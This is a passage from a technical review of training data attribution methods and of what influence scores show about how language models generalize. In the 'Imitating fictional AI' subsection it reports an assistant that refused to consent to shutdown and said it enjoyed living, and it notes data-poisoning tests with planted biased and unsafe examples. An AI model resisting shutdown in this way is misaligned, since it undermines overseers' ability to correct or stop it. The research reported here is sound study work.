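The theorem describes the worst case, but selecting examples by Shapley value works well under some conditions. One is that the data are a mixture of good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts. Another is that each example has a fixed weight, and the measurement always rises with the total weight of the selected examples. In experiments with logistic regression, this method was better at avoiding bad examples than at choosing among good ones. The highest-valued examples from clean datasets did about as well as random ones, but when many labels were wrong, the highest-valued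 examples came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, agree with this diagnosis but argue that the values are still useful if one keeps a separate value for each query. A given training example usually either helps or harms a particular query, whatever else is in the training set. The sum of the chosen examples' values for that query therefore predicts fairly well whether the model will answer it correctly. Their method, NASH, picks examples one at a time to maximize

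$$\sum_{q}-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(q)\Big)$$

M is the set of chosen examples, φᵢ(q) is the value of example i for query q, and λ determines how quickly returns diminish. Once the chosen examples have a high total value for a query, further examples that help with that query add little.

This solves the problem of the three clients. When clients 1 and 2 have the same data, their combined values for the three kinds of question are 1, 1 and 0. For clients 1 and 3, the values are ½, ½ and 1. Both sets add up to 2, but the more even set scores higher because of diminishing returns, so NASH selects clients 1 and 3.

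In tests ranging from logistic regression to fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, NASH selected better data than random selection or ordinary Shapley values at every subset size. Calculating a separate value for each query requires almost no extra computation, because the same training runs already provide each model's performance on every query.

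## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is right?

An influence score predicts the result of a training run that usually nobody does. For a small model, researchers can do the run and check the prediction, but the result also depends on chance. If two runs on the same data differ by more than the effect of removing an example, a single retraining gives almost no evidence about that example's influence.

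Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without each training image. They trained ten times on each training set and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave them 50 models trained with an image and 50 trained without it. For every pair of training and test images, they then used a t-test to compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the training image had no effect.

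When the starting parameters differed between runs, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When only the batches differed, the averages were 0.03 and 0.49. The effects were harder to detect in larger networks. For the digits, when only the batches differed, adding a third layer raised the average from 0.03 to 0.37, and a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA had an average of 0.79.

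These p-values are only a rough guide. If the models were independent and removing an image had no effect, the p-values would average about 0.5, so the higher averages suggest that the test is too conservative. This is probably because each model trained without an image shares its random seed with one trained on the full dataset. Much of the noise then cancels in the average effect, but the test still includes it. In most of the experiments, some pairs did have stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those. But finding them takes many retraining runs, which attribution methods are meant to avoid.

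### How noise limits the score of a perfect method

Ilyas and Engstrom's split of the prediction error has one part that depends on the data and one that depends only on the seed. The second part limits how well any method can score. Suppose a method perfectly predicts the average result for every training subset. Its expected correlation with the measured results is then about

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{seed}}/k}}$$

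V_data is the variance of the average results across subsets, V_seed is the variance across seeds, and k is the number of seeds per subset. If V_seed is three times V_data, a perfect method scores 0.50 with one seed, 0.79 with five and 0.95 with 30. Single examples have much smaller effects, and if V_seed is 100 times V_data, a perfect method scores 0.10 with one seed.

Repeating the original run with the same seed and batches removes this limit, but the result then applies only to that run, as with MAGIC. In *DATTRI-LLM* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues used this approach to compare their attribution software with another library, Bergson. They trained GPT-2 on 512 passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Their version of AdamW-influence had an average Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes in loss. Bergson's version of MAGIC reached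 0.833 and took longer. Training lasted only 16 steps, which gave the runs little time to diverge, so the correlations may be lower for longer training. In separate speed tests, Liu and colleagues report that their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

### Scores that change from run to run

Influence scores also depend on chance. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two training images of the same class. One image scored high when it was used early in training and much lower when it was used later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK were all inconsistent in this way, so deleting data based on one run's scores may not have the expected effect on the next run.

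Averaging over runs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose removing example A always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the others. On average, both removals have the same effect. A developer who will retrain only once can count on a small gain from removing A, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing B.

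Panda and colleagues define an example's influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether the example was included. If the results with and without it follow two bell curves of equal width, the influence is the distance between their centers, in standard deviations. They use a theorem from privacy research to argue that training approaches this case when it consists of many similar steps.

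Measuring this distance directly would take hundreds of retraining runs. f-INE instead collects gradients during a single run and trains a second model alongside to cancel out shared trends. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one with the example and one without. The influence score measures how far apart the two resulting sets of similarities are.

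In a test of f-INE, researchers added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models that uses cosine similarity. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three random seeds, relative to their average size.

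But stable scores can still be wrong. A method that ignored the model and only counted shared words would give the same scores every time. In Nguyen and colleagues' first experiment with digits, cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the real leave-one-out effects. The researchers call such scores overconfident.

### Predicting how the distribution of models changes

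In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how removing an example changes the distribution of models that different seeds produce. The difference can be a change in the average measurement or its variance, or it can be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match the other.

These choices can identify different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. On MNIST, the method predicted that removing certain training images would reduce the variance between models while barely changing the average, and retraining confirmed this. A developer could use such predictions to make training more repeatable.

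In this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining does not prove a method is bad, because the effect of a single example is hard to measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose versions of the LDS that test predictions of the variance or the Wasserstein distance instead of the average.

Their theory gives a new justification for influence functions. Let r be the difference that removing example z makes to the parameters, as estimated by unrolling. Averaged over batches, each training step changes it as follows:

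$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(z)$$

The first term is what remains of the earlier difference, and the second is the new difference from leaving z out of this step. For a single parameter with a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 2 and (1/n)∇ℓ(z) = 6, r is 0.6 after one step and 2.68 after ten, and it approaches 3, which is 6 divided by the curvature. In general, r stops changing when it equals (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), the parameter change in the influence formula.

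This argument requires the parameters to settle at a local minimum, but the loss does not have to be convex. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace and the example's gradient to be zero in directions where the loss is flat. Unrolling can also leave an extra difference in those flat directions, which influence functions omit. In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, this omission barely mattered, and the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

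The theorem describes training run to convergence. Training of large models usually stops earlier, and Schioppa and colleagues showed that small differences between runs can grow during training. Both methods also rely on derivatives, so their agreement does not show that either predicts the effect of removing a large group of training examples.

### When effects do not add up

Most methods estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores. In convex models, this ranks groups surprisingly well. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested this on 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the test difficult, most groups consisted of similar examples or of examples with large influence on the same query. The predicted effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual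 effects of retraining logistic regressions without each group, although the predicted sizes were often far off.

The correlation was also high, at 0.77 to 0.86, for groups of sentences by the same paid worker. The number of sentences a worker had written did not predict their influence. But theory does not guarantee such good results, and the researchers built artificial data for which the predicted effects had the wrong sign.

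Finding the group with the largest effect is harder than ranking given groups. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that taking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail to find that group, even in linear regression. One reason is that influence functions ignore leverage, but even the exact effects of single points, which account for leverage, don't sum to the group's effect.

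Similar points can hide each other's influence. If a regression contains c copies of a point, each with leverage h, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

When a training set contains three copies of a point, each with a leverage of 0.3, removing all three changes a prediction 21 times as much as removing one. If removing one copy changes the prediction by 1, and removing any one of three unrelated points changes it by 5, the unrelated points get the highest scores. But removing all three unrelated points changes the prediction by 15, while removing all three copies changes it by 21. Two removals that each raise a prediction can also raise it less together than one of them does alone.

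A better procedure is to remove the top-ranked example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. In tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, the groups this found had more influence than those found by a single ranking, at every group size. It would still miss the three copies, because it would start by removing one of the unrelated points. Refitting after every removal also takes far more computation.

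### What the usual tests wrongly reward

Each of the common tests can give a good result to a method that is wrong in an important way:

| Test | What researchers check | What can wrongly score well |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Whether scores match the effects of removing single examples | A ranking that is right overall but wrong about the most influential examples |
| LDS | Whether sums of scores predict results on random subsets | Scores that add up well but miss the joint effect of similar examples |
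| Removal and retraining | Whether the query's result changes without the top-ranked examples | A list that removes much of one class and so changes the class balance |
| Planted errors | Whether mislabeled or poisoned examples rank near the top | A detector of unusual examples that ignores their effect on the query |
| Further training | Whether training on the top-ranked examples improves the query's result | Gradient similarity, which predicts the next step but not the effect of removal |

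Hu and colleagues question whether a high LDS means that a method is better or only that it fits the assumption that effects are additive. Random subsets make this problem worse. If a cluster has ten near-identical examples, only one in 1,024 random halves of the data leaves out all ten. A test with 100 subsets will usually not include that case, although it is the one that matters to someone who wants every version of a text removed.

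Class balance can affect removal tests because removing many examples of one class makes the model less likely to predict it. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* includes a dataset labeled automatically by simple rules, each of which gave only positive or only negative labels. Rules that labeled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not, and class balance was at least part of the reason. Removing random examples of the same class would be a useful control.

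When researchers plant errors in the training data, they know which examples to look for. But they also need to show that these examples caused the behavior. *Under the Influence* does this for grammatical patterns by training a second model without those examples.

Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment gives direct evidence that tests based on further training favor gradient methods. The average scores of influence functions and gradient similarity correlated with the effect of one more training step on the example, but not with average leave-one-out effects. Chang and colleagues' comparison of influential and fact-stating sentences is also a test based on further training.

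### DATE-LM

The LDS is impractical for large language models, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution scores are useful for selecting training data, finding unsafe examples, and finding the passages behind a fact. The benchmark compares gradient-based methods with simpler ones that measure shared words or the similarity of the model's internal representations.

For data selection, each method chooses examples that should help with a target test, and the researchers train a model on them. For the safety task, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds refusals of harmful requests, which are safe but resemble the unsafe examples in style. For the fact task, they replace names in the training passages with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that matching words helps less.

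The table gives results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The first column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after fine-tuning on the selected data. The safety columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The last column is the share of relevant passages in the top 50.

| Method | Data selection | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples with safe look-alikes | Facts |
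|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5% | – | – | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2% | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 58.4% | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0% | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

For data selection, the gradient methods did no better on MMLU than selecting data at random, though they took 11 times as much computation. Three random selections gave accuracies between 59.4% and 60.9%, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance. A weighted version of representation similarity did best, with 62.4%.

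Selecting pretraining data for a model with 1 billion parameters also made little difference. At the later of two training stages, average accuracy on seven tests was 49.8% with random data and 50.3% with data selected by either BM25 or gradient similarity. A classifier that rates how educational a web page is did best, with 50.6%.

The safe refusals lowered the scores of every attribution method and of representation similarity, but barely affected the best classifiers built to detect unsafe text. The score of one such classifier, Wildguard, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The test measures whether an example is unsafe, not whether it changed the model, so this result does not show that Wildguard is better at attribution. A refusal can strongly influence how a model answers a harmful request, so a correct attribution method might rank it highly.

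*DATE-LM* concludes that attribution consistently beats simpler methods at finding facts when shared words don't reveal the answer. The share of relevant passages found supports this for only one of its three models, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. For a Llama model of about that size, gradient cosine similarity and LESS beat representation similarity, but the other gradient methods did worse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient and representation similarity were practically tied, and LESS did worse than both. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients helped a great deal. For the largest model, it raised the share of relevant passages that gradient similarity found from 0.226 to 0.626.

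No method was best at every task. The benchmark is useful for choosing a method for a particular task, but a good result on it is weak evidence that the method predicts what retraining would do.

### Do different methods agree?

Methods that all estimated the same effect well would rank documents similarly. In their November 2026 study of 12 methods, Schoenegger and Roth found little correlation between rankings based on different kinds of information. They also used 35 fine-tuned models to test whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

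Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. For methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared words and the other used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model. Results varied little between base models, so the disagreement between methods does not seem to be specific to one model.

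Plain gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other's selections well, even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that one method can sometimes replace another despite a low correlation. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that exactly reversed another's ranking would therefore count as a perfect predictor, but it would be useless as a replacement unless users knew to reverse its ranking.

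They also read some of the documents that each method rated as similar. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. The other methods they examined were more likely to match documents with similar behavior, such as refusals of harmful requests and statements about when a model's knowledge ends.

The low agreement is another reason not to use BM25 as a filter before computing gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did in some experiments. Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering instead with a method of the same kind that needs less compute. They did not retrain any models, so their study cannot show which methods are right. But if two methods rank the same documents in unrelated orders, at most one of them can accurately predict the effect of removing those documents.

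## What do influence scores show about how language models generalize?

A language model that solves a word problem may have seen that problem in training or learned the method from other problems, and the answer looks the same either way. Influence scores might help tell the two cases apart, because one can check whether the highest-scoring training passages contain the answer or only resemble it. Grosse and colleagues were the first to try this on large language models, using EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

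Each query was a prompt with a completion, and each score estimates how much adding a copy of a passage to the training data would change the completion's log-probability. Here, a positive score means the completion would become more likely. A score of 1 would multiply its probability by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 would raise it by about 11%. Many completions came from an early AI assistant built on a larger, fine-tuned model. Because the scores cover only pretraining, they concern how a response became possible, not why the finished assistant gave it.

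For most of their findings, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each instead of filtering the training data by shared words. They estimated that 5 million passages would usually contain as many highly influential ones as the word filter finds. Ten million passages were still only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some with higher scores.

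### Many small influences

A few passages had far higher scores than the rest, but none came close to explaining a completion alone. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages, or 50,000 out of 5 million, accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues also plotted scores for eight queries to the largest model, where scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. They conclude that many passages together produced these completions.

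The researchers reached a similar conclusion by reading the top passages. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a sentence or followed a paragraph's train of thought. To check that their method could detect copying, they used six well-known passages as queries, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Each passage appeared among its own top results. The method can therefore detect verbatim copying, although it might miss subtler kinds of memorization.

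### Larger models and abstract similarity

The top passages for the smallest model often shared only a few words with the query, while those for the largest model shared its theme. One query was a word problem about a girl selling hair clips. A top passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the largest model was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a search algorithm with its variable names replaced by single letters. The smallest model's top passage repeated those letters, while one of the largest model's top passages was the same algorithm in another programming language. For simple facts, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

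The evidence for this striking pattern comes mostly from reading examples. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether these were errors or real influences. They also sometimes showed the second-, third- or fourth-ranked passage because it was more interesting. They computed influence scores for the same completions in all four models. The smallest model might never have produced some of these completions, so its scores may be weak evidence of how it generalizes in its own answers.

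The evidence on languages is more systematic but covers only two queries. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for each query, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the passages' influence scores. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew steadily with model size.

### Word order

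To study word order, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own passages and computed the influence each would have. One query was an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Passages that mentioned the office before the name scored high, even when reworded. Passages that put the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no difference. Their remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, not its connection to the office.

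The same effect appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 passages had the English text first. Reversing the order cut their influence by at least a factor of ten, although one displayed example fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

A possible explanation is that a model's lower layers represent the preceding words and its upper layers predict the next ones. Learning to predict "Zorald Pfaff" would then change different parameters from learning to represent it as input. However, influence functions only describe small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn to connect the two orders over a full training run.

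### Imitating fictional AI

In three of the queries, the assistant talked like a dangerous AI. In one, it refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living. For the largest model, the passages with the highest influence scores for that query were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, along with a story about a man close to death in a desert. The top passages for the other two queries were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI.

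Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the assistant was imitating such texts, and as weak evidence that it wasn't planning toward goals of its own. The evidence is weak because a general ability to plan might come from many passages, none of which would stand out. The behavior could also be harmful even if it is imitation.

The findings thus rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

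| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many passages contribute to each response | Statistics on millions of scores |
| Influence depends on word order | Scores for passages written or rearranged as a test |
| Influence crosses languages more in larger models | Scores of ten passages for each of two translated queries |
| Larger models generalize more abstractly | Reading top passages |
| Assistant responses are rarely copies | Reading top passages, with six quotations as a check |
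| Dangerous-sounding responses imitate training text | Reading top passages for three queries |

Paid readers also judged most of the top passages for seven queries to be relevant. But a passage can be relevant without having caused the response, and the study included no retraining to test for causation.

### Learning procedures instead of answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They drew six passages at random from every training batch, for a total of 5 million passages, or 2.5 billion tokens.

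Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, the result of two-step arithmetic (7B model only), or the solution of a linear equation (35B model only). The models could solve at least 80% of such problems. Their completions included the intermediate steps, so the scores measure influence on those steps as well as on the final answer.

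If a model learns a method and applies it to different numbers, the same passages should influence all questions that need that method. To test this, Ruis and colleagues took each pair of questions and computed the correlation between their influence scores across 5 million passages. For the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between slope questions and only 0.06 between factual questions. Reasoning questions of different types were mostly uncorrelated, so the results do not suggest a general reasoning skill.

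Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, also ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. The same few documents kept recurring. There were only 20 different ones, including a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line.

Documents containing the answer, by contrast, rarely ranked high for reasoning questions. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model, even when they counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

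### Could shared format explain it?

Worked answers to slope questions share a method, but they also list the coordinates, subtract them in the same order, and use much the same phrases. Passages with that layout could influence all of these answers, even if the passages calculate something other than slope.

Ruis and colleagues tested this with control questions that look similar but need no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for real slope questions. They also counted how many pairs of questions of the same type had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with an unrelated one:

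| Questions | Model | Pairs above the comparison level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

For linear equations, they conclude that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation. For slopes, there is fairly good evidence that the correlation reflects more than superficial similarity, but the control is incomplete. The control question resembles a slope question, but its answer does not go through the same list of steps. A better control would keep the layout of the answer and change the calculation. Format can have a large effect. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, for questions about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. Both answers are short sentences that end with a word in quotation marks.

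The missing answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The comparison is informative for arithmetic, because a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions, in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, the search found answers to only three steps, so the top documents may have lacked answers because the sample hardly contained any. A model might also rely on rare documents that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens would miss, which Ruis and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

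The scores suggest that code has large effects, both positive and negative, on text like the reasoning questions, but not that it specifically teaches reasoning. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were 50 to 62 times as common in the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. Other code was about twice as common as expected across a wide range of ranks. Code was also overrepresented among the most negative scores and among the top documents for the control questions.

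Ruis and colleagues retrained only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then repeated this without the 2,000 most influential ones. Accuracy without those questions was 38%, compared with 43% after removing examples selected using TracIn and 57% after removing random examples. This is good evidence that the scores can identify useful fine-tuning examples, but it doesn't test whether the model learned to calculate slopes from the slope documents during pretraining.

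Training experiments offer some indirect support for the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract data generated by algorithms improves later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of such data improve particular algorithmic skills. These experiments change the training data and observe the result, which is stronger evidence of cause than an influence score. But artificial sequences are very different from web pages about slopes, so the experiments only make the explanation more plausible.

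### Averaging scores over kinds of text

Scores for single documents are noisy, and readers can easily make up an explanation for the top few. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by sorting the documents before looking at any scores. The study used OLMo3-7B, a model whose developers have published its training data. Automatic classifiers gave each web document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which makes 576 kinds of text, such as customer-support pages about literature. The researchers sampled about 10,000 documents of each kind, 5.7 million in total.

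The scores come from TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' gradient-based method, and are averaged over all documents of the same kind and all questions in a test. Four multiple-choice tests covered social reasoning, scientific reasoning, knowledge of social science, and knowledge of science and mathematics. Comparing them can separate the effect of the subject from that of the skill, reasoning or knowledge.

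The profiles of social and scientific reasoning differed more sharply than those of the two knowledge tests. Both short texts about personal relationships and long documentation scored high for social reasoning. A search limited to text that seems social could easily miss the documentation.

The average of 10,000 independent errors is about 100 times smaller than a typical single error, so these results should be much less noisy than a ranking of documents. Averaging does not remove a bias that all documents of a kind share. If TrackStar scores text laid out like a multiple-choice question too highly, the average for such text will also be too high. The classification also left out Wikipedia and specialized collections of code, mathematics and scientific papers, so the map cannot establish whether code supports reasoning, and it gives an incomplete account of scientific skills.

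Matlin and colleagues then used unlearning, which means training a model further to make it forget chosen data. Unlearning high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning, lowered the matching test score more than unlearning random text from the same topic did. They call this partial validation. The result shows that the scores identify text the trained model is sensitive to. But a model that has unlearned literature may differ from one that was never trained on it, because unlearning can damage skills the model could have learned just as well from other texts.

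### Removing a pattern and looking for it

None of these studies could check its influence scores against a known right answer for pretraining data. *Under the Influence* provides one for small models by comparing each with a second model trained without the sentences that contain a chosen pattern. When only the model trained on the full data gets a query right, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

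The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed four grammatical patterns from the training data, one at a time, and in other experiments facts that link two names, such as a city and its country. When they removed sentences that correctly use words like "anymore" in negative contexts, the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance.

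To isolate the pattern, they scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. The table shows the highest share of the top ten sentences that contained the removed pattern or fact, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens. The last column compares this with BM25, which only matches words:

| Pattern or fact removed | Best influence method | BM25 |
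|---|---|---|
| "There are few" and similar phrases | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "Anymore" and similar words | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and similar words | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC gave the best results on grammar and came a close second to TrackStar on facts. In practice, there is usually no wrong sentence to subtract from the correct one. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for three of the five kinds of query, but not for the "anymore" and "himself" queries.

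Most of the other top sentences for grammar were related to the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which also match a pronoun to a noun. These sentences may well help a model learn the pattern, but they weren't enough without the removed ones, since the second model also trained on them and still got the query wrong.

For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as a city and a date. The researchers attribute the fragments to dividing by the gradient's length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

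The low figures for facts may be too low. A sentence counted as correct only if it contained both names, but for less common names the researchers had also removed sentences with just one of them, so some sentences counted as wrong could have helped cause the difference. Facts were also harder to isolate. Removing them lowered accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and just 261 facts qualified for the test.

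### What the controlled test means for the earlier claims

The test supports broad claims based on many scores more than claims about particular passages. In most experiments, sentences with the removed pattern scored higher on average than the rest, which is encouraging for methods that average over kinds of text. But the top ten often included related sentences and left out the ones that made the difference. The same could be true of the science fiction in Grosse and colleagues' study and the slope documents in Ruis and colleagues'. These texts may plausibly have contributed, but their high ranks do not show that the models needed them.

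If influence methods often rank sentences that state a fact below sentences that mention only one of the names in it, an answer can matter without appearing near the top of the ranking. Its absence there is then weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on it. Ruis and colleagues' comparison still has some force, because they used the same method for factual and reasoning questions and found answers far more often for the factual ones.

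The models in the controlled test were much smaller than those in the earlier studies, and the researchers used only one random seed. If larger models generalize more abstractly, related passages may matter more in them than they did here. Researchers could use the same design to test this for procedures by removing every document that explains a method, retraining the model, and checking whether it can still use the method. Ruis and colleagues consider such retraining extremely expensive for a 7B model, but it should be feasible for a simpler skill that a small model can learn.

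## Can a language model's statement be traced to a source document?

A reader who asks where a model got a fact may want a document that supports it or the training documents that caused the model to output it. Influence methods are designed to find the documents that caused the output, but researchers have often tested them on finding documents that support the fact, which is much easier to check.

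Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, which they call fact tracing, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express, removed a name from each, and fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, to fill in the gaps. The queries were facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, and the correct sources were the sentences expressing those facts.

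One study tested a version of TracIn with cosine normalization, the similarity of the model's internal representations, and BM25, which doesn't use the model. To save computation, the first two methods ranked only a few hundred candidates per query. The candidates included every correct source, so the test was easier for these methods than a full search.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct source. It is 1 if a correct source always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second. Recall is the share of correct sources in the top ten. For real facts, Akyürek and colleagues ran each model-based method on the model before and after fine-tuning, and the table shows the better result:

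| Method | MRR, real facts | Recall, real facts | MRR, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 61% | 0.88 |
| Gradient similarity (TracIn) | 0.62 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.64 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Both similarities added together | 0.68 | 62% | 1.00 |

BM25 was clearly better at ranking a correct source first, though the methods found about the same share of sources overall. One possible reason is saturation, since mT5 had already been pretrained on all of Wikipedia and would have small gradients on sentences stating facts it had nearly learned.

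The researchers invented 5,000 entities so that the model could not have learned facts about them in advance. They gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which made matching words less useful. Both model-based methods then beat BM25, a word-matching method, although they again ranked only selected candidates.

The gradient method's scores on the real facts suggest that it was partly just matching text. It scored 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining but only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, even though the model learned to answer these queries during fine-tuning.

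### How BM25 ranks passages

BM25 adds up a score for each query word that appears in a passage. In a common version, the score of passage d for query q is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\ln\Big(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\Big)\cdot\frac{c_t\,(k+1)}{c_t+k\,(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar L)}$$

N is the number of passages, nₜ is the number that contain the word t, and cₜ is the number of times t occurs in passage d. The length of d is |d|, and the average passage length is L̄. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction makes each further repetition of a word count for less, and lowers the scores of long passages. Typical settings are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

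Suppose the query is "Cadillac formed Detroit", and that out of a million passages, 100 contain "Cadillac", 1,000 contain "Detroit" and 50,000 contain "formed". The words then have weights of 9.2, 6.9 and 3.0:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Says that Cadillac was founded in Detroit | 16.1 |
| Describes driving a Cadillac to Detroit | 16.1 |
| Mentions Detroit ten times but not Cadillac | 13.6 |
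| Says that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, but is twice the average length | 11.4 |
| Says that a band formed in Detroit | 9.9 |

All the passages except the fourth have average length. BM25 can't distinguish between the first two, but it works well for fact tracing because a passage that contains both names often states the fact. *FASTTRACK* (2024) selects supporting passages directly instead of ranking everything by relevance. On Akyürek and colleagues' real facts, it reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91, more than 80% higher than BM25's.

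### TrackStar

Testing a method on a few hundred candidates can hide serious weaknesses. When Chang and colleagues repeated such a test with TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but this fell to 0.001 when TRAK had to search all 19.6 million sentences in their Wikipedia collection. They attribute this mostly to TRAK's lack of normalization and to its use of one correction factor for a whole passage instead of one per token.

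Their own method, TrackStar, turns each training passage and each query into a short vector in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the optimizer's running estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient. This stops parameters whose gradients are always large from dominating the result.
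3. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, using two small matrices per block of layers, as LoGra does.
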